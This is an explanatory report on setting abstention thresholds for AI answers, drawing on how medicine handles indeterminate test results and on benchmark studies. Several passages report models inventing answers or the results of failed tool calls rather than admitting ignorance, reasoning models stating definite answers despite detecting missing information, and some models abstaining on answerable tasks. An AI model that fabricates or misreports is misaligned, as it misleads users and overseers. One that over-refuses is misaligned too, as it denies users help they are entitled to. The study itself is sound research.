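# Setting abstention thresholds for AI answers: lessons from indeterminate medical test results

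## What an indeterminate test result is and how it compares with a model that declines to answer

Many medical tests have a third possible result between positive and negative, which laboratories report as "intermediate", "indeterminate" or "equivocal". For many of these tests, a written rule sets how wide this middle range is and what the doctor should do with a patient who falls in it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have something like a third result too. Instead of giving an answer that may be right or wrong, a model can reply that it does not know or pass the question on. Whoever deploys a model has to decide when it should do this, and medicine has decades of practice with decisions of this kind. This report covers only answers withheld because they may be wrong. Refusing a request because it is harmful is a separate matter with its own rules.

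Doctors use the FIB-4 score to look for scarring of the liver (fibrosis) in people at risk of fatty liver disease. It combines a patient's age with two liver enzymes and the platelet count from a routine blood sample. Doctors who follow the guidance of Oxford University Hospitals treat a score below 1.3 as low risk in patients aged 35 or over, and refer anyone above 2.67 to a liver clinic. A score between these thresholds, such as 1.8, is "indeterminate". The patient then has a second blood test, called ELF, and the result determines whether she is referred to the clinic. Other hospitals use a scan as the second step. In *Spare Me the Jab*, a teaching case from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, a woman with a FIB-4 above 1.3 had an ultrasound-based scan of liver stiffness, which read 12.5 kilopascals (kPa), high enough to count as high risk.

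When researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model answered the question about Jordan and declined the one about Batkin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, on by default, that makes the model state that it has too little information. Internal features that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off. When the researchers artificially activated those features, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar to the model but it has no other information about the person.

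*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which three chatbots gave wrong answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Models vary widely in how often they guess like this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put that share at 81 percent for GPT-5 at its high setting and 64 percent for Grok 4, the two models with the highest accuracy in the test. On the firm's current list, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest figure is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini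 4 Argon. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two lists are not strictly comparable, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### One cut-off and its two kinds of error

A test needs a range between positive and negative only when some ill and healthy people have the same score. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, points out that tests without this overlap are extremely rare. Dounel, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Validation of Clinical Care Pathways for Metabolic Dysfunction–Associated Steatotic Liver Disease*, measured FIB-4 in 209 people with type 2 diabetes in San Diego and used a magnetic resonance scan of liver stiffness to establish who had significant fibrosis. The median FIB-4 score was 1.9 in people with fibrosis and 1.2 in people without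 it, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. With a single cut-off at 1.3, the percentages they report work out as follows for 1,000 such people.

| | Significant fibrosis | No significant fibrosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIB-4 of 1.3 or more (positive) | 135 found | 348 false alarms | 483 |
| FIB-4 below 1.3 (negative) | 55 missed | 462 cleared | 517 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

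Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of people tested who have the condition, here 190 of 1,000, or 19 percent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 135 of 190, or 71 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 462 of 810, or 57 percent.

Both of those figures are calculated down the columns, but a doctor reading a test result does not know which column her patient is in, so she needs figures calculated across the rows. Predictive value is the probability that a positive (or negative) result is right in a given population. A negative result is right for 462 of 517 people, or 89 percent. A positive result is right for 135 of 483, or 28 percent, so nearly three in four positive results are false at this cut-off.

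Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 1.0, Dounel and colleagues found a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 28 percent. In the 1,000 people, that means 23 missed cases instead of 55, and 583 false alarms instead of 348. Only 34 participants had significant fibrosis, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the trade-off itself is not in doubt. Predictive value also changes with prevalence, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For a test with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, Landsheer calculates that a positive result is right 95 percent of the time if half of those tested are ill, but 68 percent of the time if one in ten is.

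Errors cluster around the score where the distributions for ill and healthy people cross. Landsheer likens a decision made there to flipping a coin. More precisely, a score at the crossing point is equally likely in an ill person and a healthy one, so it doesn't change the doctor's estimate of the probability of illness, which in San Diego was 19 percent before the test. A repeat measurement may well fall on the other side of that score.

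The indeterminate range is the band of test scores between two cut-offs in which the laboratory reports neither a positive nor a negative result. Its width is partly a property of the test and partly a choice. Coste and Pouchot (2003), in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, show that it depends on how far apart the average scores of people with and without the disease are, how much the measurements vary, and how many errors of each kind the people using the test can tolerate. The range can include a large share of those tested. On the Fibrosis-4 (FIB-4) index, 44.5 percent of participants in San Diego scored between 1.3 and 2.67. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Fibrosis-4 (FIB-4) index for advanced liver fibrosis* reports that 27.4 percent of a group of Qatari patients were at "intermediate risk" on the same index.

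Medical usage is looser than this definition. The EQUATOR Network, which publishes guidelines for reporting medical research, counts any result that is neither positive nor negative as indeterminate, including a biopsy that contained no usable cells. Its *Indeterminate results* mentions frequencies of up to 40 percent. It is useful to distinguish a failed sample from a middling score because they call for different responses.

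### Words for not answering

Abstaining is the general term for withholding an answer. A model declines when it abstains and nothing further happens, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Michael Batkin. To defer is to withhold the answer while another check, another model or a person deals with the question; the Oxford patient with a score of 1.8 is a medical example. To escalate is to defer to a responsible person because delay or error could do serious harm. Often the software around the model takes these steps, rather than the model itself.

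Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. High coverage is not good in itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in that language. Its coverage of Māori questions is zero, and it makes no errors on them. Deciding when to decline is harder for a model that has learned some Māori, because some of its answers would be right.

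Sorting those answers requires a confidence score, which is any number used to estimate the probability that a model's answer is correct. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or from asking the model how sure it is. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers, so about 80 percent of the answers scored at 80 percent should be right.

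A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two models. Model A reports 90 percent confidence on every question and gets 90 percent of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but its score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B reports 95 percent confidence when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong, and it is right 80 percent of the time. Its average confidence is too high, so it is less well calibrated, but any cut-off between 60 and 95 percent would withhold all its wrong answers and none of its correct ones.

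### Two ways to carry the medical method over

Comparing a blood test with a language model can mean two things, and a cut-off chosen for one meaning can be badly wrong for the other.

In the error-detection mapping, the "condition" is that the model's answer is wrong, and the confidence score is the test for it. Low confidence counts as a positive result. The table above then applies to questions as well as patients. Suppose a model would get 190 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a confidence cut-off catches errors with the same sensitivity and specificity as FIB-4 at 1.3. The system withholds 483 answers, of which 135 were wrong and 348 were correct. It releases 517, of which 55 are wrong. Coverage is 52 percent, and the error rate among the answers users see drops from 19 percent to just under 11 percent. Whether this reduction justifies withholding 348 correct answers depends on how much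 harm an error does.

An experiment supports treating abstention this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded each model's confidence in its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 percent of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. For the other four, confidence in the first round predicted which questions a model would abstain on in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of rival explanations such as the question's topic. The researchers could use this pattern to work out an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also strengthened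 the internal confidence signal, which made the model abstain less, and weakened it, which made the model abstain more. The models are now dated, and multiple choice is a simplified setting. Still, the comparison with medical tests is more than an analogy, because something like a score and a cut-off was already at work inside the models before anyone imposed one from outside.

The quality of the test varies from model to model. Cacioli compared four small open models and found that on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence score. For all four, the score was weakest on science and technology. The results also depended on the reference standard, the method that establishes who is really ill or which answer is really wrong. In earlier versions of the work, an automatic grader missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers,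 mostly because the right name was inside a longer sentence. One of the main findings disappeared after the grading was fixed.

The prevalence of wrong answers depends on both the model and the questions, so it changes when the developer replaces the model or users ask harder questions. In medicine, by contrast, replacing a test such as FIB-4 with a better one does not change how many people have fibrosis.

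In the case-classification mapping, the model takes the place of the blood test. For example, a clinic might use a model to score incoming patient messages for urgency. The condition is that the message is urgent, which is a fact about the patient. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the model flags, and prevalence is the share of all messages that are urgent. The medical method applies directly.

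An urgency score of 50 percent means different things under the two mappings. It is the middle of the scale for case classification but the worst possible score for error detection, because whichever label the model picks has an even chance of being wrong. If the clinic holds back every message scored between 20 and 80 percent, its two cut-offs on urgency are equivalent to a single cut-off of 80 percent on confidence in the label.

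### Why a second threshold needs a third action

A choice between answering and declining needs only one threshold. The expected value of answering rises with the probability of being right, while the value of declining stays the same, so the better choice changes at a single point. Kalai and colleagues base their proposal for scoring models on this. They would state the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above the threshold implied by that penalty. If an error loses three times as many points as a correct answer earns, the threshold is 75 percent. A middle range would serve no purpose here because the model has no third action to take.

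The same is true of the liver test. If a doctor could only refer a patient or send her home, the indeterminate band from 1.3 to 2.67 would be useless, because each patient in it would still leave either with a referral or without one. A patient who is told her result is indeterminate and gets no follow-up is in practice treated as if the result were negative.

When the FIB-4 score is very low, fibrosis is so unlikely that a scan is not worth doing. When the score is very high, the patient will be referred to a specialist whatever the scan shows. The lower and upper thresholds mark the range in which a scan is worth doing because its result could change what happens next.

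The San Diego figures show how the third action reduces specialist referrals. Among the 159 participants whom Dounel and colleagues followed through the whole pathway, 47 percent had a FIB-4 of 1.3 or more, and with only one cut-off all of them would have gone to a specialist. With the scan in between, 17.6 percent of the participants did. The pathway still missed nine people with significant fibrosis. Eight of them had scored below 1.3, so the pathway did not send them for a scan. Lowering the first threshold to 1.0 cut the misses from nine to three and raised the number of people needing a scan from 67 to 112.

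For a language model, the third action might be to have a search tool or a second model check a draft answer before the user sees it. If the draft is almost certainly right, the check takes time and money but rarely changes anything, so the system should answer. If the draft is almost certainly wrong, the check will nearly always reject it, so declining at once saves time and money. Deferring makes sense for the drafts in between. The two thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of error does and how much time and money the check takes.

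A system that can answer, decline or pass a question on for follow-up may still need only one threshold. Suppose the follow-up is a human expert who answers from scratch and does equally well whatever the model's confidence was. Handing over the question is then either always better than declining or never better, so the only threshold needed is between the model's answer and the better of those two alternatives. The same can be true of looking things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low rates of guessing suit systems that route questions to outside tools. If the tool does about equally well on every question the model passes to it, one threshold is enough. Before copying medicine's two cut-offs, a team should therefore check that its follow-up helps most when the model's confidence is intermediate.

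### Where the comparison is weak

Every hospital calculates a FIB-4 score with the same formula, but a model's confidence score can change with the model version and the prompt. The rate of wrong guesses fell by 38 percentage points between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, so a threshold tuned on the older version would have been out of date on the day of the upgrade. When a prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100, models cluster on a few round values (in one experiment that Cacioli cites, three values made up more than 78 percent of the responses), and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tests the design of the scale itself. A blood test also addresses one condition, while a chatbot's reply about a drug may contain a dozen correct statements and one dangerous mistake. Kalai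 and colleagues count a reply with any falsehood in it as an error, which is convenient for proofs but crude in practice. A hospital sets its cut-offs for one disease whose consequences it knows fairly well, whereas a general-purpose model gets questions with very different stakes, from the meaning of an acronym, where an invented answer does little harm, to the load limit of an elevator, where one could kill someone.

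## Sort the reasons for having no answer, because each needs a different response

A medical test can fail to give a clear answer because the sample spoiled in transit, because the score fell between the cut-offs, or because the test worked correctly but produced a finding that nobody yet knows how to interpret. Repeating the test often solves the first problem but does little for the other two, so a doctor needs to know why an answer is missing before deciding what to do. Someone using an AI model likewise needs to know why it abstained before deciding how to respond.

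The usual names for these results come from *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987). An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard for adequacy. An intermediate result makes disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive one. An indeterminate result, in the paper's narrower sense, leaves the probability of disease unchanged, such as a score that is equally likely in people with and without the disease.

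The San Diego liver study contains an intermediate result, a FIB-4 score between 1.0 and 1.3, which provides a little information about whether someone has fibrosis. Among 1,000 people like the study's participants, 32 of those with fibrosis and 235 of those without it would have a score in this range. Such a score is about 0.6 times as common in people with fibrosis as in people without it, and it lowers the estimated probability of fibrosis from 19 to 12 percent. The indeterminate range between a hospital's two cut-offs can include both scores like this and scores that provide no information.

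A simpler division is more useful for deciding what to do next. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) separates invalid results, where the test did not work, from valid ones that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. If skin bacteria contaminate a urine culture, the doctor can repeat it. Repeating a valid test that gave a middling score should give roughly the same score. Landsheer similarly notes that more measurements can determine a patient's true score, but they can't show whether the patient is ill if ill and healthy people share that score.

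The original version of STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, listed the three types separately. The 2015 version does not, but researchers following it should report how often such results occurred and why, since ignoring them can bias the accuracy figures. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, most articles on inconclusive results treat them as a single group.

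### A failed test can be a warning

From about the tenth week of pregnancy, a mother's blood contains enough DNA from the placenta for a laboratory to screen for extra chromosomes, such as the third copy of chromosome 21 that causes Down syndrome. Sometimes the laboratory cannot report a result. *Analysis of retest reliability for pregnant women undergoing cfDNA testing* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions failures in extracting, copying or sequencing the DNA. Another common cause is that too little of the DNA in the sample, usually less than 4 percent, comes from the placenta.

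A failed screen can be a sign of a problem with the fetus, because a low share of fetal DNA is more common with certain chromosomal disorders, as Onyeije (2025) points out in teaching slides for clinicians. But a low share is also more common early in pregnancy and in women with a high body mass index, so most failures have a harmless explanation.

The size of the added risk depends heavily on the comparison. The risk of one of the three main trisomies (21, 18 and 13) is 5.4 percentage points higher after a first failed screen than after a low-risk result, or about 130 times as high. That ratio is so large partly because hardly any pregnancies with a low-risk result are affected. The odds of a chromosomal disorder after a first failure are 2.2 times those in all pregnancies where the screen produced a result, after adjustment for other differences between the women (95 percent confidence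 interval 1.1 to 4.4). After a second failure the estimate is 2.6, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 10.8, too wide to show whether failing twice is worse than failing once.

A doctor who treats a failed screen as "nothing found" therefore underestimates the risk. She can order a second blood sample, but she should also tell the patient about the added risk and offer a diagnostic test, which examines the chromosomes directly. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's *Cell-free DNA screening for aneuploidies*, the current American specialist guidance, includes separate recommendations for inconclusive results.

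Failed tests carry information in other parts of medicine too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury* counted an ankle as injured when pain or swelling stopped examiners from completing a ligament test, because a clinician would have suspected an injury.

### A clear reading that nobody can interpret

Genetic tests produce the opposite problem. A laboratory may read a gene such as BRCA1 correctly and find a rare change in it, but nobody knows whether that change raises the risk of cancer. Geneticists call this a variant of uncertain significance. Sequencing the gene again would only give the same result. Interpreting the change requires more evidence from other families or laboratory experiments, and neither the patient nor her doctor can supply enough of it right away.

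In joint 2015 guidelines, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology advise doctors not to base clinical decisions on a variant of uncertain significance. A woman should not have her ovaries removed because of one. Her family history may still justify extra monitoring, as it would have without the test.

Records from Myriad Genetics, a large testing laboratory, support this caution. Between 2006 and 2016 it tested about 1.45 million people for inherited cancer risk and found 26,670 different variants of uncertain significance. It reclassified 7.7 percent of them, about 91 percent of those to benign or likely benign and about 9 percent to disease-causing or likely disease-causing. Many of the reclassified variants occurred in several patients, so the changes affected about a quarter of the uncertain findings reported to individual patients.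 Doctors who treated every uncertain variant as dangerous would have been wrong about the great majority of those later reclassified. But some patients did need a corrected report, so a laboratory that reports an uncertain result needs a way to reach the patient later.

### One low score, five possible reasons

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram. She asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which determines the dose.

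Suppose a veterinary clinic runs a chatbot that answers only when its confidence score is at least 75 percent. The chatbot drafts a reply about the dose with a score of 40 percent, so it should withhold the draft. But the clinic can't tell from the score what the chatbot should do instead, because any of the following situations could have produced it.

| Reason | What went wrong | Closest medical case | Response |
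|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified question | The owner left out the dog's weight | A FIB-4 request without the patient's age | Ask |
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know the strength of this brand's tablets | A score between the cut-offs, which a second test can settle | Look it up |
| Conflicting sources | The prescription says 5 mg per kilogram, the discharge note 0.5 mg | A high blood score and a normal scan | Present both |
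| Question nobody can answer | The owner wants the dose that guarantees no relapse | A variant of uncertain significance | Decline and explain why |
| Tool or retrieval failure | The search of the clinic's records timed out | A failed fetal DNA screen | Retry |

If the clinic's chatbot ran a web search for every low score, it would solve the tablet-strength problem but wouldn't find the dog's weight. It might find a typical weight for the breed, and a wrong dose based on that weight would look well researched. If the chatbot always asked the owner for more details, it would bother her about a time-out she can't fix.

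Presenting both sides suits a dispute among historians, but an owner who is given two doses that differ by a factor of ten still doesn't know how much to give, so the chatbot should escalate the question to the vet. A retry can also fail. If long records time out more often, and the sickest animals have the longest records, the failures are not random, just as they are not in fetal screening. The chatbot should then report that it could not check the record, because saying it found no problem there would falsely reassure the owner.

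The clinic could have the model give a reason along with each score, but it would need to test those reasons on cases where staff know what went wrong, because a model that handles one kind of problem well may handle another badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, in eight kinds of situation where they should hold back. Some of these situations are apparent before the task starts and others only during it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53 out of 100, but its scores for individual situations ranged from 27 to 86.

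In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tested models on answering from supplied documents, many models relied on a single source when the documents contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained, but it also abstained on about 26 percent of the tasks for which it had enough information, compared with 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its perfect record on contradictions may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

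Training has made models more likely to admit tool failures. OpenAI disabled its models' browsing tools or made them return errors, then counted how often a model misrepresented what had happened, for example by inventing the information it had failed to retrieve. The rate was 61 percent for o3 and 11 percent for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. On questions about charts with the images removed, the rates were 87 and 9 percent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools or missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

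### What AbstentionBench found

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models notice that a question has no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and sorted them into six scenarios. Four of these fit the table above: underspecified context, underspecified intent, answers that nobody knows, and stale information, where the model should look up current information. In the fifth, subjective questions, the model should usually set out more than one view. In the sixth, false premises, it should correct the premise. The benchmark doesn't cover questions that a model can't answer because a tool is broken.

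The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by taking problems from standard math and science tests and deleting everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve them. A second model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

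Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Underspecified questions, subjective questions and questions with false premises were among the hardest. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. A model can also achieve high recall by abstaining too often. In Inspect Evals' public reimplementation of *AbstentionBench*, the smaller Llama model had a recall of 66 percent on a sample of 2,104 questions, but only 54 percent of its abstentions were on questions that called for abstention.

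Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in math and science, where it improved accuracy. The models often invented numbers that were missing from the question. Sometimes their chain of thought contained doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that the training rewards confident, definite answers too strongly.

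Later work on other small and medium-sized open models supports this finding. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining overall. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that such models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. This is more hopeful than if the models failed to detect the problem, because developers can change what training rewards. When Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded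 models for stopping once they had established whether crucial information was missing, abstention improved by 14.7 percent on average.

Newer commercial models do better, but unevenly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 in thinking mode has a recall of 53 percent on AbstentionBench, up from 44 percent for o3. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three later models on one dataset from each scenario. The table shows their recall in percent.

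| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| Underspecified intent | 100 | 84 | 96 |
| Subjective | 86 | 93 | 100 |
| Underspecified context | 62 | 68 | 62 |
| False premise | 56 | 59 | 67 |
| Stale information | 73 | 36 | 20 |

The samples seem to have been small, since the scores for subjective questions are consistent with multiples of 1/14. The results for stale information may also be misleading. By default, the benchmark treats a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between two dates in late 2024, but a model trained on later data may know the new answer. Gemini 3 abstained least on this dataset and had the highest accuracy. The weak results for underspecified context are harder to dismiss, because every model lacks the numbers left out of a math problem.

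AbstentionBench counts a request for clarification, an "I don't know" and a warning about uncertainty all as abstentions, so its scores don't distinguish between them. A chatbot that told the dog's owner that nobody can know the right dose would score as well as one that asked for the dog's weight.

When a model has only one way to abstain, its response doesn't show why it abstained. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one and asked again. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63 percent of the questions when the correct answer was there and on 74 percent when it was not. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on 36 and 47 percent, and the average increase across all eight models was only 5 percentage points.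 A small increase need not mean that a model reasons badly, because a model that doesn't know the Arctic finding has good reason to abstain both times. But abstaining for lack of knowledge calls for looking up the research, while abstaining because none of the options is right calls for telling the user so, and the models chose the same "I abstain from answering" in both cases.

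## Put a price on each error and derive the thresholds

Once a system has dealt with the abstentions that call for a clarifying question, a retry or an explanation, it is left with drafts that may simply be wrong. Whether to release one depends on both its confidence score and how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. A score of 85 percent is plenty for a trivia question but too low for a dose of insulin. Medicine has had a formula for making this kind of decision since 1975.

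### The treatment threshold

In that year the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating a patient who has it brings a benefit B, compared with leaving her untreated. Treating a patient who doesn't have it does a harm H, again compared with no treatment. Across many patients with the same p, treatment gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H. The two are equal when p = H/(H + B), which Pauker and Kassirer wrote as:

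treatment threshold = 1/(1 + B/H)

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. A doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10 percent if the benefit is nine times the harm, but only above 90 percent if the harm is nine times the benefit.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula from the value of each of the four possible outcomes (ill or healthy, treated or untreated), which makes it clearer what belongs in B. Suppose, with invented figures, that a blood thinner prevents serious harm in 8 of every 100 patients with a blood clot and causes serious bleeding in 1 of every 100 people who take it. The benefit is 7 rather than 8, because patients with a clot can bleed too. The harm is 1, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5 percent. For a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as the effects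 of a clot, the harm is 2, the benefit drops to 6 and the threshold rises to 25 percent.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, once in the probability of an error and once in the weight given to it. This mistake is easy to make with a language model. If a confidence score estimates the chance that an answer contains no *dangerous* error, the threshold should be based on the harm of a dangerous error. If the score estimates the chance of no error at all, the threshold should be based on the average harm of all errors, including harmless slips. Using that average with the first kind of score counts the rarity of dangerous errors twice and sets the threshold too low.

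### The same formula for answers

For a language model, let p be the probability that a draft answer is correct. A correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs L, the error penalty. Releasing the draft is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero when p is above the answer threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues use this formula in their scoring proposal, which is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold with B = 1 and H = L. Releasing the answer corresponds to treating the patient, and the answer being correct corresponds to the patient being ill. In the error-detection mapping, the condition was instead that the answer is wrong. Penalties of 1, 9 and 99 give thresholds of 50, 90 and 99 percent.

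The formula can also be rearranged as L = t/(1 − t) to find the weight that an existing threshold gives to errors. A team that releases every draft scored above 80 percent weights one error as heavily as four correct answers, whether or not anyone discussed it. Never letting the model abstain amounts to a threshold of zero, which makes L zero and gives errors no weight.

C. K. Chow had already published the general rule for machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The rule is usually stated with a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and r for a rejection. The system should then answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − r. A penalty of L = 9 corresponds to r = 0.1, which makes declining a tenth as bad as an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject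 Option* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that r should be below 0.5 when there are two possible answers, because otherwise tossing a coin would be at least as good as rejecting.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case. Under this rule, a hospital could require 99 percent confidence for an answer about insulin and 75 percent for one about a vitamin supplement. Most research assumes a constant cost, according to the 2021 survey, which acknowledges that real costs may vary.

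Applying the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a draft's probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80 percent threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent. A rough score can therefore be good enough if it is accurate near the threshold. But Chow's rule is optimal only for true probabilities, and a language model's confidence score is at best an estimate.

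### A check turns one threshold into two

Five years after publishing their first formula, Pauker and Kassirer extended it to include a diagnostic test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and act on the result. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write both thresholds in terms of the test's sensitivity, specificity and cost, and their formulas apply to language models almost unchanged.

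Suppose a system can check a draft before releasing it. The check passes correct answers with probability Se and catches wrong ones with probability Sp. It costs c, measured in the same units as L, so c = 0.1 means a tenth of the value of a correct answer. If the draft passes, the system releases it, and otherwise it declines. The three options have these average values:

| Action | Average value |
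|---|---|
| Decline | 0 |
| Check, then release if the draft passes | p·Se − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)L − c |
| Answer unchecked | p − (1 − p)L |

Setting the value of checking equal to zero gives the lower threshold. Declining is best below

(L(1 − Sp) + c) / (L(1 − Sp) + Se)

Setting the value of checking equal to that of answering gives the upper threshold. Answering unchecked is best above

(L·Sp − c) / (L·Sp + 1 − Se)

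Suppose an assistant drafts drug doses for nurses, and a second program can recalculate a dose from the hospital's drug reference. As illustrative values, let L = 9, Se = 0.95, Sp = 0.90 and c = 0.1, though a real hospital would probably set a much higher penalty for a dangerous dose. Without the check, the assistant should release drafts that have more than a 90 percent chance of being correct and decline the rest. With the check, it should decline below 54 percent, release drafts unchecked above 98 percent, and send those in between to the second program.

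The check brings a large gain for drafts in the middle range. Of 1,000 drafts with an 85 percent chance of being right, 850 are correct and 150 are wrong. Releasing them all gives 850 − 1,350, a loss of 500, so without the check the assistant should decline every one. The check lets through about 808 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. Subtracting 135 for the wrong answers and 100 for the checks leaves a gain of about 573.

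As the cost of a check rises, it is worth using on fewer drafts. At c = 0.7 the range shrinks to between 86.5 and 90.8 percent, and above c = 0.765 no draft is worth checking, which leaves the single threshold of 90 percent. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most when the probability is exactly at the treatment threshold. In the units used here, its value at that point, before subtracting its cost, is t × (Se + Sp − 1), or 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. A team can use this formula to find the highest worthwhile cost before it builds anything. If a person does the check, c should also reflect the other cases that person could be reviewing.

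In the example, even a free check (c = 0) is worth running only when the draft's probability of being correct is between 48.6 and 99.4 percent. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain the limits of such a range. At the lower limit, a positive test result raises the probability of disease exactly to the treatment threshold, and at the upper limit, a negative result lowers it to that threshold. Outside the range, no result would change the decision. If a dosing draft starts at 40 percent and passes the check, its probability of being correct rises to about 86 percent, which is still below the 90 percent threshold, so the assistant should decline it anyway.

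The formulas assume that the check works equally well on all drafts. That is doubtful when the check is another language model, since two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the first may make them with high confidence. Suppose the check catches only half of the wrong answers among high-scoring drafts. Recalculating the upper threshold with Sp = 0.5 lowers it from 98 to just under 97 percent. It is correct to check fewer drafts, even though the system has become more dangerous, because a poor check is less useful. The team should look for a more independent check, such as a calculation from the drug reference.

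Several groups have applied the same logic to chains of models. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), a small model can answer, abstain, or pass the question to a larger, more expensive model. The larger model can also abstain, so a chain of two models has three thresholds. The method sets all three together to minimize the combined cost of errors, computing and abstentions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating an estimate of whether the weaker model's answer will be correct while that model is still writing, and uses the estimate to decide when to hand the question to a stronger model.

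### Where the prices come from

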